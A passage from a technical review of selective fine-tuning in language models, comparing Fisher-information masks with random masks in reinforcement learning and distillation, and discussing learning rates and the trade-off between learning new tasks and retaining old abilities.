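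### Training only the high-Fisher weights

Training with a mask is a more practical test. Zhang and colleagues selected the weights with the highest Fisher information in the original model, froze all the others, and ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over four training runs, tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Weights trained | Number of weights | MATH-500 | Share of full gain |
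|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 22.7% | 0% |
| Top 0.05% by Fisher | 0.9 million | 49.7% | 80.0% |
| Top 0.1% | 1.7 million | 51.4% | 85.2% |
| Top 0.5% | 8.6 million | 54.0% | 92.9% |
| Top 1% | 17.2 million | 55.0% | 95.9% |
| Top 5% | 86 million | 56.0% | 98.8% |
| All | 1.72 billion | 56.4% | 100% |

Training a random 1% of the weights reached only 31.1% at the same learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier retrained models with masks of this kind, but they needed a full training run to choose the weights. Computing the Fisher masks requires only the original model and 800 problems, and no rewards.

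These small masks probably work so well because a small fraction of the weights holds most of the Fisher information. The averages that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the top 1% of weights hold about 88% of the total, measured per token, and that the top 0.05% hold about 80%.

The experiment shows that training only the high-Fisher weights is enough to get most of the gain. It doesn't show that those weights are necessary, which could be tested by training only the other 99%. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work whether such masks preserve a model's earlier abilities. Their masks saved no memory or time because the software still computed every gradient.

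The results were similar in on-policy distillation. The student was the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded its responses. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information and the top 1% by gradient overlapped by 35.7% at the start and 47.9% after 20 large training steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, training the top 1% of weights produced 99.5% of the full gain in average accuracy, and training the top 0.5% produced 89.5%.

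The mask did better than full training on another measure. The student solved 55.0% of the problems at least once in eight attempts after training the top 1%, compared with 47.5% after full training. With only 30 problems, the difference is about two problems, which is weak evidence that the mask improves learning.

### Does the ranking last?

A mask chosen before training is less useful if other weights become the most sensitive during training. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the Fisher information every 250 steps during full training. They found that 71 to 78% of the original high-Fisher weights were still in the top group, depending on the cutoff and the step. For the top 1%, the figure was 76.7% after 250 steps and 73.2% after 1,000.

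Most of the turnover had happened by the first check. The model may have changed quickly at the start, or two estimates from 800 responses may differ somewhat even for the same model. Comparing two separate estimates for the original model would show how much of the turnover is noise.

The ranking of weights by Fisher information was more stable than the Fisher values themselves. Average Fisher information per token fell by about half over the run, and nearly all of that fall was among the highest-Fisher weights. This would be expected if the model became more confident. Fisher information in the weights outside the original top 1% rose by about 17% from the start of the run to the end.

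Fisher values may also be more persistent in some layers than in others. In *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) fully fine-tuned an image-segmentation model to find cracks, and repeatedly compared each layer's distribution of Fisher values with the same layer's previous distribution. The average change was 11 times as large in the layers that changed most as in the nearly stationary ones.

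Rostami and colleagues compared distributions and did not track individual weights, so their result doesn't contradict the results for language models. A layer's distribution and the ranking of its weights are separate properties, and either can change without the other. Their result is still a reason to recompute Fisher information during training when comparing layers.

### Why most weights have low Fisher information

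The concentration of Fisher information depends partly on which tokens the model considers likely. Let $j_a$ be the change in token $a$'s logit when weight $i$ grows slightly. Differentiating the softmax shows that the log-probability of $a$ changes by $j_a$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the $j$ values. Squaring this and averaging over the model's probabilities $p$ gives the variance described earlier, which is the Fisher information at one position $s$ in the text:

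$$f_i(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p}[j_a] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim p}\big[(j_a-j_b)^2\big]$$

The last expression compares two tokens drawn independently from the model.

Suppose that after "She drank a cup of", a weight changes the logit of "tea" by 1.0, "coffee" by 0.9 and "gravel" by −2.0. If the model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of one half each, the probability-weighted variance of these changes is 0.0025. If all three tokens were equally likely, it would be 1.94. The variance is small in the first case because the weight changes the logits of "tea" and "coffee" by nearly the same amount, which barely affects their relative probabilities.

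To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens drawn from the model's probabilities with pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, after the same text. The average for pairs drawn from the model's probabilities was 0.16 times the average for uniform pairs before training and 0.04 times after 1,000 steps. They conclude that likely tokens respond more similarly to a change in a weight than uniformly drawn tokens do.

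But the test also counts pairs in which both draws are the same token, where the difference is zero. If a model is 90% confident in one token, two draws match at least 81% of the time. If they matched 84% of the time on average, the ratio would be 0.16 even if different likely tokens responded no more similarly than random ones. The result therefore shows that the model's probabilities greatly reduce Fisher information, but not how much of the reduction comes from confidence and how much from likely tokens responding similarly. Leaving out the matching pairs would help separate the two.

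The explanation is also more about the general level of Fisher information than about which weights have more or less of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain how the architecture and pretraining determine which weights have low values.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid these weights?

These results seem to conflict with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that reinforcement learning avoids weights where the loss has high curvature. But the two studies measured different things:

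| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of sensitivity | Diagonal model Fisher | Principal weights, as a stand-in for curvature |
| Measure of learning | Gradients, and scores after training with a mask | Changes in stored 16-bit weights, and scores after training with a mask |
| Size of masks | 0.05 to 5% of weights | 50 to 74% of weights |

Both sets of results can be true because AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily change a weight much. When the gradients are noisy, that typical size is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{F_i}$, so the Fisher information largely cancels out and how far a weight moves depends mainly on $\rho_i$.

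Suppose one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another and the same correlation with the signal. Using only the diagonal, the two would compare as follows:

| Update rule | Relative movement | Relative effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| AdamW with noisy gradients | About the same | About 100 times |
| Most reward for a given KL divergence | One tenth | The same |

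Zhu and colleagues' theory resembles the last row, where limiting KL divergence favours changes to low-Fisher weights. AdamW does not solve that constrained problem exactly, so limiting the change in output does not by itself determine which weights change.

The top 1% of weights hold about 88% of the Fisher information, so if all weights moved equally far, that 1% would account for the same share of the predicted change in output. This rough estimate ignores interactions between weights, but it would explain how 1% of the weights can produce most of the gain even when the full update is spread over many more.

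A related result connects Fisher information with movement directly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that for simple stochastic gradient steps under roughly constant conditions, a weight's expected squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\theta_i)^2\big] = \eta^2\sigma_A^2\,C_i\,F_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared training signal. $C_i$ depends on how well the signal aligns with the weight's score and on the noise in the weight's gradient. Ranking weights by expected squared movement therefore matches ranking them by Fisher information only if $C_i$ is similar across weights. This relationship does not hold under AdamW because of its rescaling.

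Luo and colleagues limited how much later training could change the weights that had moved most on earlier tasks. This preserved those tasks much better than limiting changes in random weights, with a final average accuracy of 67.3% compared with 56.2%. Movement therefore helps identify weights that matter for earlier tasks, but this result doesn't show that those weights have high Fisher information.

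Rounding hides more of the movement in large weights, so principal weights may also receive large gradients and move as far as other weights without their stored values changing.

It is also unclear whether principal weights have high Fisher information. At one token position, a weight's gradient is its input times the error at its output, neither of which is the weight's size. Rostami and colleagues approximate a weight's Fisher information as the product of one value for its input and another for its output. If this approximation holds in language models, high-Fisher weights should form bands along rows and columns, much like the stripes that Zhu and colleagues found in the locations of updates. Comparing a Fisher map with an update map for the same model would show whether the bands and stripes coincide.

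The mask experiments are also consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues trained either the principal or the non-principal half of the weights, and the scores differed by only about 1.5 points. If high-Fisher weights are spread over both halves, each half contains millions of them, and fewer than a million were enough for 80% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' model.

### Is the same true of layers?

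Zhang and colleagues ranked all weights together and did not report which layers the top 1% came from, so their results don't show which layers to train. Those 17.2 million weights could be spread evenly over all 28 layers or concentrated in a few. Many may be in the table of token vectors, which holds 18% of the model's weights and is not part of any layer. Some may be normalisation gains, each of which rescales one entry of a token's vector.

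Pang and colleagues measured Fisher information by layer, mainly to justify a measure that is easier to compute, the similarity between a layer's input and output. They used this similarity to decide where to put adapters. They did not measure how an unrestricted update is distributed across layers.

The closest direct comparison comes from Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a passage and name up to 10 of its own 28 layers to update. They then trained LoRA adapters in those layers on statements derived from the passage and merged the adapters into the model. They rewarded layer choices that led to correct answers about the new passage and penalised choices that made the model forget earlier passages.

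One experiment compared the layers chosen for each of 100 test passages with the same number of layers that had the highest Fisher information. It used the empirical Fisher on the new statements, summed over each layer's seven projection matrices. The two sets overlapped by 45.1%, with a reported uncertainty of 1.6 points, compared with 35.7% for random layers. Without the penalty for forgetting, the overlap was 41.0%. When ten layers are chosen, an overlap of 45.1% means about 4.5 layers in common, compared with 3.6 for random layers.

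The overlap is better than chance by only about one layer in ten, and it doesn't show that the model selected layers according to their sensitivity to a particular passage. Its choices favoured the last layer. If the last layer usually has high Fisher information, a fixed preference for it would also raise the overlap. Comparing the chosen layers with the Fisher ranking for a different passage would show how much of the match is specific to the passage.

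Other results from Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed preference for certain layers explains part of the success. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1% accuracy on earlier passages at the end of the sequence, compared with 20.5% for the learned choices. Choosing layers did help the model learn, since accuracy on each passage right after its update was 35.4% with the learned choices and 28.8% with the last ten layers. But after two more rounds of training, the model produced only 5 different lists of layers for 100 passages under one version of the reward and 33 under the other, and accuracy right after each update was no lower than before.

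More importantly, this experiment compares Fisher information with the layers a model chose for adapters. Whether unrestricted training changes high-Fisher layers more than others is still an open question. An experiment to answer it could extend Zhang and colleagues' set-up:

1. **Measure Fisher information before training.** Compute the model Fisher on the new task and on material the model should retain. Report it separately for each layer, each module and the token table.
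2. **Train all weights.** Keep the weights in 32-bit precision so that rounding doesn't hide small changes. For each layer, record the size of the average gradient, the distance moved and the predicted effect on the output. Recompute the Fisher information at intervals.
3. **Vary the training.** Compare AdamW with plain gradient steps, and SFT with reinforcement learning, at matched learning rates and with several random seeds. One model has only 28 layers to compare, so the experiment needs several models.
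4. **Train selected layers.** Compare the layers with the highest Fisher information, those with the lowest, random ones and evenly spaced ones. Use the same number of layers each time, and find the best learning rate for each choice. Test both the new task and earlier abilities.

Layers with high Fisher information should have larger gradients. With plain gradient steps, they should also move further than other layers. If AdamW largely cancels this effect, they should not move much further, which would fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer.

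Two additional masks could test whether the original 1% Fisher mask helps mainly by choosing the right layers and modules or by choosing the right individual weights. The first would train as many weights in each matrix as the original, but choose them at random within the matrix. If it worked nearly as well as the original, the main benefit would come from the choice of layers and modules. The second would train the top 1% of weights by Fisher information within every matrix, so that every layer trained the same fraction of its weights. If the second mask worked nearly as well as the original and the random one did not, the benefit would come from the choice of individual weights, and ranking the layers by Fisher information would add little.

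## Would a random choice of weights do as well?

Updating a random 1% of a model's weights can be enough for reinforcement learning, but probably only with a much higher learning rate than full training uses. Two studies from 2026 that updated random subsets of weights reached opposite results, most likely because one raised the learning rate for small subsets and the other didn't. Both studies chose individual weights, so neither shows that choosing layers at random would work.

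### Twenty masks with almost nothing in common

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large neural network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well on its own. Finding this "winning ticket" usually takes repeated training and pruning. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) propose that pretrained language models contain so many winning tickets that almost any random subset of their weights is one.

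One experiment used reinforcement learning to train three small Qwen2.5 models, two with 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion, on mathematics or on sorting names alphabetically. Each mask limited training to a random 1% of the entries in every weight matrix. Nearly all of the 20 masks tested did as well as training all the weights, or better.

In the larger model, each mask contained about 15 million weights and shared only about 150,000 of them with any other mask. Random drawing guarantees such a small overlap. All the masks worked despite having so few weights in common, which is strong evidence against a single small set of weights that training must change.

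Adewuyi and colleagues also tried smaller masks, drawing five at random for each size. Performance stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller models and 150,000 in the larger one. Training collapsed more often with masks than without.

At the same budget, a random 1% mask beat training only in the first layer or only in the last layer for every model and task. This suggests that spreading a small update across all the model's layers helps. However, the comparison used one random mask and didn't test training only in the middle layers.

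### The argument from a low-rank Fisher matrix

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result with the full Fisher matrix, including the interactions between weights that the diagonal leaves out. Any such matrix has perpendicular directions $v_i$ with sensitivities $\lambda_i$, and a small update $\delta$ changes the output by

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top\delta)^2$$

The explanation makes three assumptions:

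1. **Low effective rank.** A small number $r$ of directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, so only $r$ numbers determine how an update changes the output.
2. **Spread-out directions.** Each direction involves many weights, with no entry larger than $\mu/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mu$ is a constant.
3. **Small steps.** Each update is small enough for the formula to hold.

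A random mask then includes a few of the weights that make up each important direction. If the mask has sufficiently more than $r$ weights, some update within it has nearly the same effect on the output as the full update. But each trained weight has to move further to make up for the frozen ones, about 100 times as far with a 1% mask.

The evidence for the first assumption is limited. Adewuyi and colleagues saved 150 gradients during one training run and estimated from them that $r$ is about 44. Those gradients could span at most 150 directions, even if the Fisher matrix has more. They were also averages over training batches, not scores for single responses. And if $r$ were 44, then according to the theory a few hundred weights would be enough, but performance had already fallen sharply at 49,000.

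Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify. It implies that no weight's diagonal Fisher value exceeds $\mu^2$ times the average. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the top 0.05% of weights hold about 80% of the Fisher information, so their mean value is about 1,600 times the overall average and $\mu$ must be at least 40. The theory's error bound grows with $\mu^2$. With $\mu = 40$ and $r = 44$, and ignoring the bound's other constants, a mask would need about 5 billion weights before the bound guaranteed anything, more than the model has. This calculation combines figures from different models, and random masks can work without a guarantee, but the result weakens the explanation.

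### A study in which random masks failed

Zhang and colleagues used random masks as controls for their Fisher masks. On MATH-500, the model scored 22.7% before training, 31.1% after training a random 1% of its weights, and 55.0% after training the 1% selected by the Fisher mask. Random masks of 0.05% and 0.1% barely improved the model, and a random 5% mask raised its score to 47.6%.

They drew two random masks of each size, and the two always scored within about a point of each other. Adewuyi and colleagues also report that one random mask is about as good as another, but the studies differ on how well random masks perform.

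The same pattern appeared in on-policy distillation, where the student started at 16.3% on a mathematics competition. With random masks of 0.5% and 1%, it scored slightly lower than that. With a random 5% mask, it reached 23.8%, only 2.5 points less than with the Fisher mask of the same size.

### The learning rate is the likeliest explanation

Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for full training, $10^{-4}$ for 1% masks and up to $10^{-2}$ for the smallest masks. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, for full training, Fisher masks and random masks.

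A noiseless example shows why this matters. Both studies used AdamW. Because of its rescaling, a weight whose gradient $g_i$ stays constant moves by exactly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. To first order, and ignoring weight decay, a step lowers the loss by

$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|$$

where $S$ is the set of trained weights. Take a model with 1,000 weights, of which 10 have gradients of size 11 and 990 have gradients of size 1. Training all of them lowers the loss by $1{,}100\,\eta$ per step. Training the ten with the largest gradients lowers it by $110\,\eta$, and training ten random weights lowers it by $11\,\eta$ on average. To keep up with full training, the first mask needs 10 times the learning rate and the random mask needs 100 times.

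The averages that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate for their own masks. It assumes that a weight's gradient is proportional to the square root of its Fisher information, and that weights within each of the reported Fisher groups are alike. The middle column below is therefore an inference and not a measurement:

| Mask | Estimated progress per step (full training = 100%) | Share of full training's gain |
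|---|---|---|
| Random 0.05% | 0.05% | 2% |
| Random 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Random 0.5% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Random 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Random 5% | 5% | 74% |
| Fisher 0.05% | 5.5% | 80% |
| Fisher 0.1% | 6.5% | 85% |
| Fisher 0.5% | 10% | 93% |
| Fisher 1% | 12.5% | 96% |
| Fisher 5% | 24% | 99% |

The gain rises steadily with the estimated progress, however the weights were chosen. The random 5% mask has 100 times as many weights as the smallest Fisher mask, but the two have similar estimated progress and similar gains. This would be expected if Fisher masks mainly learn faster at a given learning rate, but it isn't proof, because they might also reach better final scores when every mask has its best rate.

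Adewuyi and colleagues' learning rates fit the same account. For 1% and 0.1% masks, the learning rate multiplied by the share of trained weights is $10^{-6}$, the same as for full training. At 0.01%, where performance fell sharply, the product is only 10% of that value in the smaller models and 40% in the larger one. They chose the rates from a sweep, so even higher rates presumably made training unstable. How small a random mask can be may therefore depend partly on how large a step the trained weights can take before training becomes unstable.

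### Earlier evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Random masks had a reputation as a weak baseline until Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tuned the learning rate for each mask size. These are their results for Llama 2 7B on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative:

| Weights trained | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
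|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5% |

The best learning rate is exactly inversely proportional to the mask's size, down to 0.01% of the weights. On other tasks the relationship was less regular. Xu and Zhang also found that low learning rates worked better the longer training lasted, so a random mask that seems to fail at a low rate may have needed more steps.

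They argue that such high learning rates don't make training diverge because, with fewer trainable weights, the loss curves less in the directions training can still take. For linear regression, they prove that this curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of trained weights, which allows larger steps. The solutions are also further from the starting point, so training needs the larger steps to reach them.

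Random masks don't always do well, even with tuning. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) trained random subsets of the weights in Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B to classify text, and tuned the learning rate for each mask size. On film reviews, Mistral reached 97.3% accuracy with 0.05% of its weights, compared with 97.4% for full fine-tuning and 97.1% for LoRA. But every run also fully trained the small final matrix that outputs the class, and training that matrix alone reached 94.9%, so the mask could account for only a small part of the final accuracy.

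On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, training a random 0.037% of the Gemma base model's weights gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for LoRA with about as many trainable parameters and 80.1% for full fine-tuning. Training a random 5% gave 80.5%. A higher learning rate might have helped the smaller mask, because the search stopped at 0.001 and Xu and Zhang's best rates for masks of similar size were often between 0.001 and 0.01. But the learning rate doesn't always have to rise in strict proportion as the share of trained weights falls. On the film reviews, Mistral's best rate for the 0.05% mask was 20 times its rate for full fine-tuning, while strict proportion would have made it 2,000 times.

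### Other differences between the two studies

The learning rate is not the only difference between the two reinforcement-learning studies:

| | Adewuyi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training steps | 100 to 150 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 responses |
| How they drew masks | The same share of every matrix | From all weights together |
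| Random masks per size | 20 at 1%, 5 at smaller sizes | 2 |

The way they drew the masks probably matters little, because a random 1% of all weights contains very nearly 1% of each large matrix. Adewuyi and colleagues took a tenth as many steps as Zhang and colleagues did with their random masks, but used a higher learning rate. If the rates stayed constant, the weights in Adewuyi and colleagues' 1% masks could move up to 20 times as far over the whole run. Their larger batches also gave them less noisy gradients. The choice of model may matter too, since some models need to learn less than others to do well on the same test.

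### What a fair comparison needs

No published study seems to have tuned the learning rate separately for Fisher masks and random masks in reinforcement learning. Xu and Zhang, Rios and colleagues, and Adewuyi and colleagues tuned it for random masks but did not compare them with Fisher masks. *GEM* (2025) trained 0.1% of the weights in supervised fine-tuning, and its method for choosing them did better than choosing at random or choosing those with the largest gradients. That method considers each weight's size as well as its gradient, and gives some layers more trainable weights than others, so its advantage doesn't show that Fisher information is a good way to choose weights.

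Comparing methods at a single shared learning rate can be misleading. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (Zhu, 2026) compared distillation on every token with distillation on a selected 5% of tokens. Training on every token did better by 10.1 points at one learning rate but by only 5.1 points at half that rate. The result supports Zhu's recommendation to report every method at every learning rate. It can't be used to predict what would happen with masks, because the experiment selected tokens rather than weights and the higher rate harmed the selective method.

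For masks, the learning-rate sweep should cover full training, random masks and Fisher masks. With a 1% random mask in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, it should run from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to at least $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and further if the highest rate does best. The rates should be chosen on problems that are not in the final test, with several random masks and training seeds for each mask size. Full learning curves would show whether training with a mask is slow or stops improving early. If the random 1% mask caught up with the Fisher 1% mask when trained at its own best rate, the benefit of Fisher selection would be mainly faster training. Fisher masks might still be easier to use, because they need a smaller increase in the learning rate and training may therefore collapse less often.

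The comparison should also test retention, because two masks with the same score on the new task can damage old abilities by different amounts. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that random masks cause more forgetting than full reinforcement learning because they can include principal weights that reinforcement learning tends not to change.

The higher learning rate is also a concern. Suppose a random 1% mask matches full training by moving each weight 100 times as far. The diagonal of the old-task Fisher matrix then predicts 100 times as much change in the model's outputs on the old task, because a hundredth as many weights each contribute 10,000 times as much. But if interactions between weights dominate, as they do in Adewuyi and colleagues' theory, the change could be about the same as with full training.

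*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* is one of the few papers that directly test retention with a random mask. A random mask over 3.46% of a small model's weights caused about as little forgetting as a mask of the same size found by repeated pruning. The test used supervised fine-tuning and ran each method only once, so it is weak evidence that the choice of weights makes no difference to retention.

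## Should high-Fisher layers be trained or protected?

High-Fisher layers can be worth training or protecting, depending on the data used to compute the Fisher information. A model can learn a new task quickly by changing weights with high Fisher information on that task, but changing weights with high Fisher information on old tasks is likely to disturb what it can already do. The best weights to train are therefore high on the new task and low on the old ones. Such weights exist only if the new and old tasks differ in where Fisher information is high, and they can differ between single weights even when they look the same layer by layer.

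The literature looks contradictory unless we distinguish Fisher information measured on the task to be learned from Fisher information measured on the task to be kept. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) describes some methods that train the weights with the highest Fisher information and others that train only the least important weights, to disturb the model as little as possible. EWC also protects high-Fisher weights, by making them harder to change, but it measures Fisher information on the task to be kept, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose their 1% masks using problems from the task to be learned.

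### The best small update under a limit on interference

Let $g$ be the negative gradient of the new-task loss, which points in the direction where that loss falls fastest. A small update $\delta$ lowers the new loss by about $g^\top\delta$. It also changes the model's outputs on old prompts by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F_{old}\,\delta$. The aim is to learn as much as possible while keeping that change below a limit $\varepsilon$:

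$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_{old}\,\delta \le \varepsilon$$

At the best update, the gradient of the goal is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $g = \lambda F_{old}\,\delta$ for some number $\lambda$. Solving for $\delta$ and choosing $\lambda$ to use up the whole limit gives

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}F_{old}^{-1}g, \qquad g^\top\delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\; g^\top F_{old}^{-1}g}$$

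With a diagonal Fisher matrix, $g^\top F_{old}^{-1}g$ is the sum of $g_i^2/F_{old,i}$ over the trained weights, so this ratio measures how useful it is to train weight $i$.

Take three modules, each with a single adjustable number, and a KL limit of 0.5:

| Module | $g$ | $F_{old}$ | Value $g^2/F_{old}$ | Movement in the best update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
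| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 |

Module 1 has the largest gradient but is the worst place to train. Its gradient is four times that of module 3, but the old tasks are 64 times as sensitive to it. The following updates all change the old outputs by the same amount:

| Update | Fall in new-task loss |
|---|---|
| Module 1 only | 1.0 |
| All modules, in proportion to the gradient | 1.3 |
| All modules, by the same amount | 1.7 |
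| Module 2 only, or module 3 only | 2.0 |
| Modules 2 and 3 in the best proportion, module 1 frozen | 2.8 |
| All modules in the best proportion | 3.0 |

An ordinary gradient step achieves less than half of the best possible result, because nearly all of the permitted interference comes from changing module 1. Freezing module 1 achieves 94% of the best result, so a simple mask can come close to the ideal update if it freezes the right modules.

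Several researchers have arrived at the same update. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) calls it the co-natural gradient and reports that it consistently reduced forgetting. *Natural continual learning* (2021) derives a similar step by limiting how far the weights move, with distance measured by how precisely the old tasks have determined each weight. The better-known natural gradient has the same form but uses the Fisher matrix of the task being learned, so it limits how fast the outputs on that task change and does not specifically protect the old tasks.

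*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* uses the Fisher matrices of both the new and old tasks. The new-task matrix sets the length of each step. The old-task matrix and stored gradients from earlier tasks determine which part of the step to remove.

*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related rule for choosing which attention heads to train, using only gradients. Let $G_{new}$ and $G_{old}$ be the lengths of the new-task and old-task gradients over the chosen heads. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the new loss falls at a rate of $G_{new}^2$, and the old loss can change at a rate of at most $G_{old}\,G_{new}$. Each unit decrease in the new loss therefore raises the old loss by at most $G_{old}/G_{new}$. Shi and colleagues conclude that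 a new task should use heads with a small old-task gradient and a large new-task gradient. If the model has just finished training on the old task, however, $G_{old}$ can be close to zero for every head, and the rule is then little help in identifying which heads are safe to train.

### What a match with high-Fisher places would mean

A weight's expected gradient is proportional to the square root of its new-task Fisher information, multiplied by $\rho_i$, the correlation between the training signal and the weight's effect. Substituting this into the value of a weight gives

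$$\frac{g_i^2}{F_{old,i}} \;\propto\; \rho_i^2\,\frac{F_{new,i}}{F_{old,i}}$$

Whether to train or protect a layer depends on both the ratio and the correlation between its new-task and old-task Fisher information, since neither value is enough on its own. If the updated layers are also those with high new-task Fisher information, the practical meaning of that match depends on how the old-task profile compares.

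If the two profiles coincide, with $F_{new}$ proportional to $F_{old}$ everywhere, their ratio is constant and Fisher information gives no reason to prefer one place over another. Training high-Fisher weights speeds up both learning and interference with old abilities. Low-Fisher weights have smaller gradients, so they have to move further to learn the same amount, and the extra movement brings back the interference. A close match between updates and high-Fisher layers would then be bad for retention, since the old abilities are most sensitive to changes in those layers.

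If the new-task and old-task Fisher profiles differ, some layers have a high ratio of new-task to old-task Fisher information, and training those layers directs learning away from the weights that matter most for old abilities. This is the only case in which choosing whole layers by Fisher information can improve the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. It requires both profiles, because the ratio can't be calculated from the new-task score alone.

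**The profiles coincide by layer but differ by coordinate.** Suppose two layers have two weights each:

| | New-task Fisher | Old-task Fisher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first weight | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Layer 1, second weight | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Layer 1, average | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Layer 2, first weight | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Layer 2, second weight | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Layer 2, average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

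Ranking layers by new-task Fisher information would put layer 1 first, even though that layer offers no better trade-off than layer 2. A mask over the first weight of each layer would have a ratio of 9, but a study that compared only layer averages would miss this option.

Even where the profiles match, changing the old outputs isn't always harmful. If two tasks need similar changes, training the same weights can help both. *TRGP* (2022), a method for learning tasks in sequence, identifies old tasks strongly correlated with the new one and reuses the weights learned for them.

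### How similar are Fisher profiles across tasks?

No study discussed here compares new-task and old-task Fisher information in a large language model at the layer, module and single-weight levels together. The available evidence covers one level at a time, and some of it uses gradients instead of Fisher information.

Pang and colleagues found that Fisher information varied across layers in much the same way for mathematics and code, both new tasks. They didn't measure it on the commonsense tests they used to check retention. If it followed the same pattern there, choosing high-Fisher layers should not have helped retention. Yet adapters in layers chosen by a proxy for high Fisher information on the new task preserved commonsense performance better than adapters in the same number of random layers. The pattern for commonsense may be different, or the chosen layers may have helped for some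 other reason.

Shi and colleagues ranked attention heads by gradient norm on mathematics, instruction-following and coding. The rankings agreed closely between samples of the same task and somewhat less between tasks, but the differences were small overall, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of a shared hierarchy of heads. This suggests that the heads best suited to learning one of these tasks are often also well suited to learning the others.

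In reinforcement learning on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, training the half of the heads with the largest gradients beat training the other half on every test, but it did not always beat training a random half. On one mathematics test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.7% with the top half and 38.6% with a random half.

The most direct evidence about individual weights comes from Iurada and colleagues. They computed the model Fisher for several tasks on the same pretrained model and selected the 10% of weights with the lowest values for each task. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.05. The overlap was above 0.7 in ViT-B/32, a small image model, and 0.3 to 0.5 in T5-Small, a small language model. It was higher in larger models of both kinds.

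The tasks may agree partly because their selections fall in the same modules. Iurada and colleagues report that their low-Fisher selections fell almost entirely in the query and key projections. In T5-Small, those projections hold roughly a fifth of the layers' weights, so two random selections within them would already have an overlap of about 0.3, the lower end of the observed range. In ViT-B/32 they hold about a sixth, which would give about 0.43, so the tasks there probably agree on individual weights as well. These estimates assume the score compares two whole masks.

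Iurada and colleagues also set the 10% of weights that were least sensitive for one task to zero, which left the model's accuracy on the other tasks nearly unchanged. This helps protect old abilities, because data from the new task can identify weights that hardly matter to other tasks either. But the result doesn't show that tasks also share the most sensitive 1% of weights, where Zhang and colleagues found most of the learning.

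Their method, TaLoS, trains only the low-Fisher weights. Under the local formula, these weights have no special advantage if they are insensitive to every task, since they need larger steps to learn. Iurada and colleagues instead argue that gradients in flat regions stay nearly constant during training, so the model behaves almost linearly and separately trained changes combine more predictably.

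*Beyond Scale* (2023) describes Task2Vec, which represents a task by the Fisher diagonal of a fixed network. For visual tasks, the distance between two of these representations tended to grow with the distance between the tasks' subjects in a taxonomy. Part of the Fisher profile must therefore be specific to the task. Most of it could still be common to all tasks, so this result doesn't show how far learning can be separated from interference.

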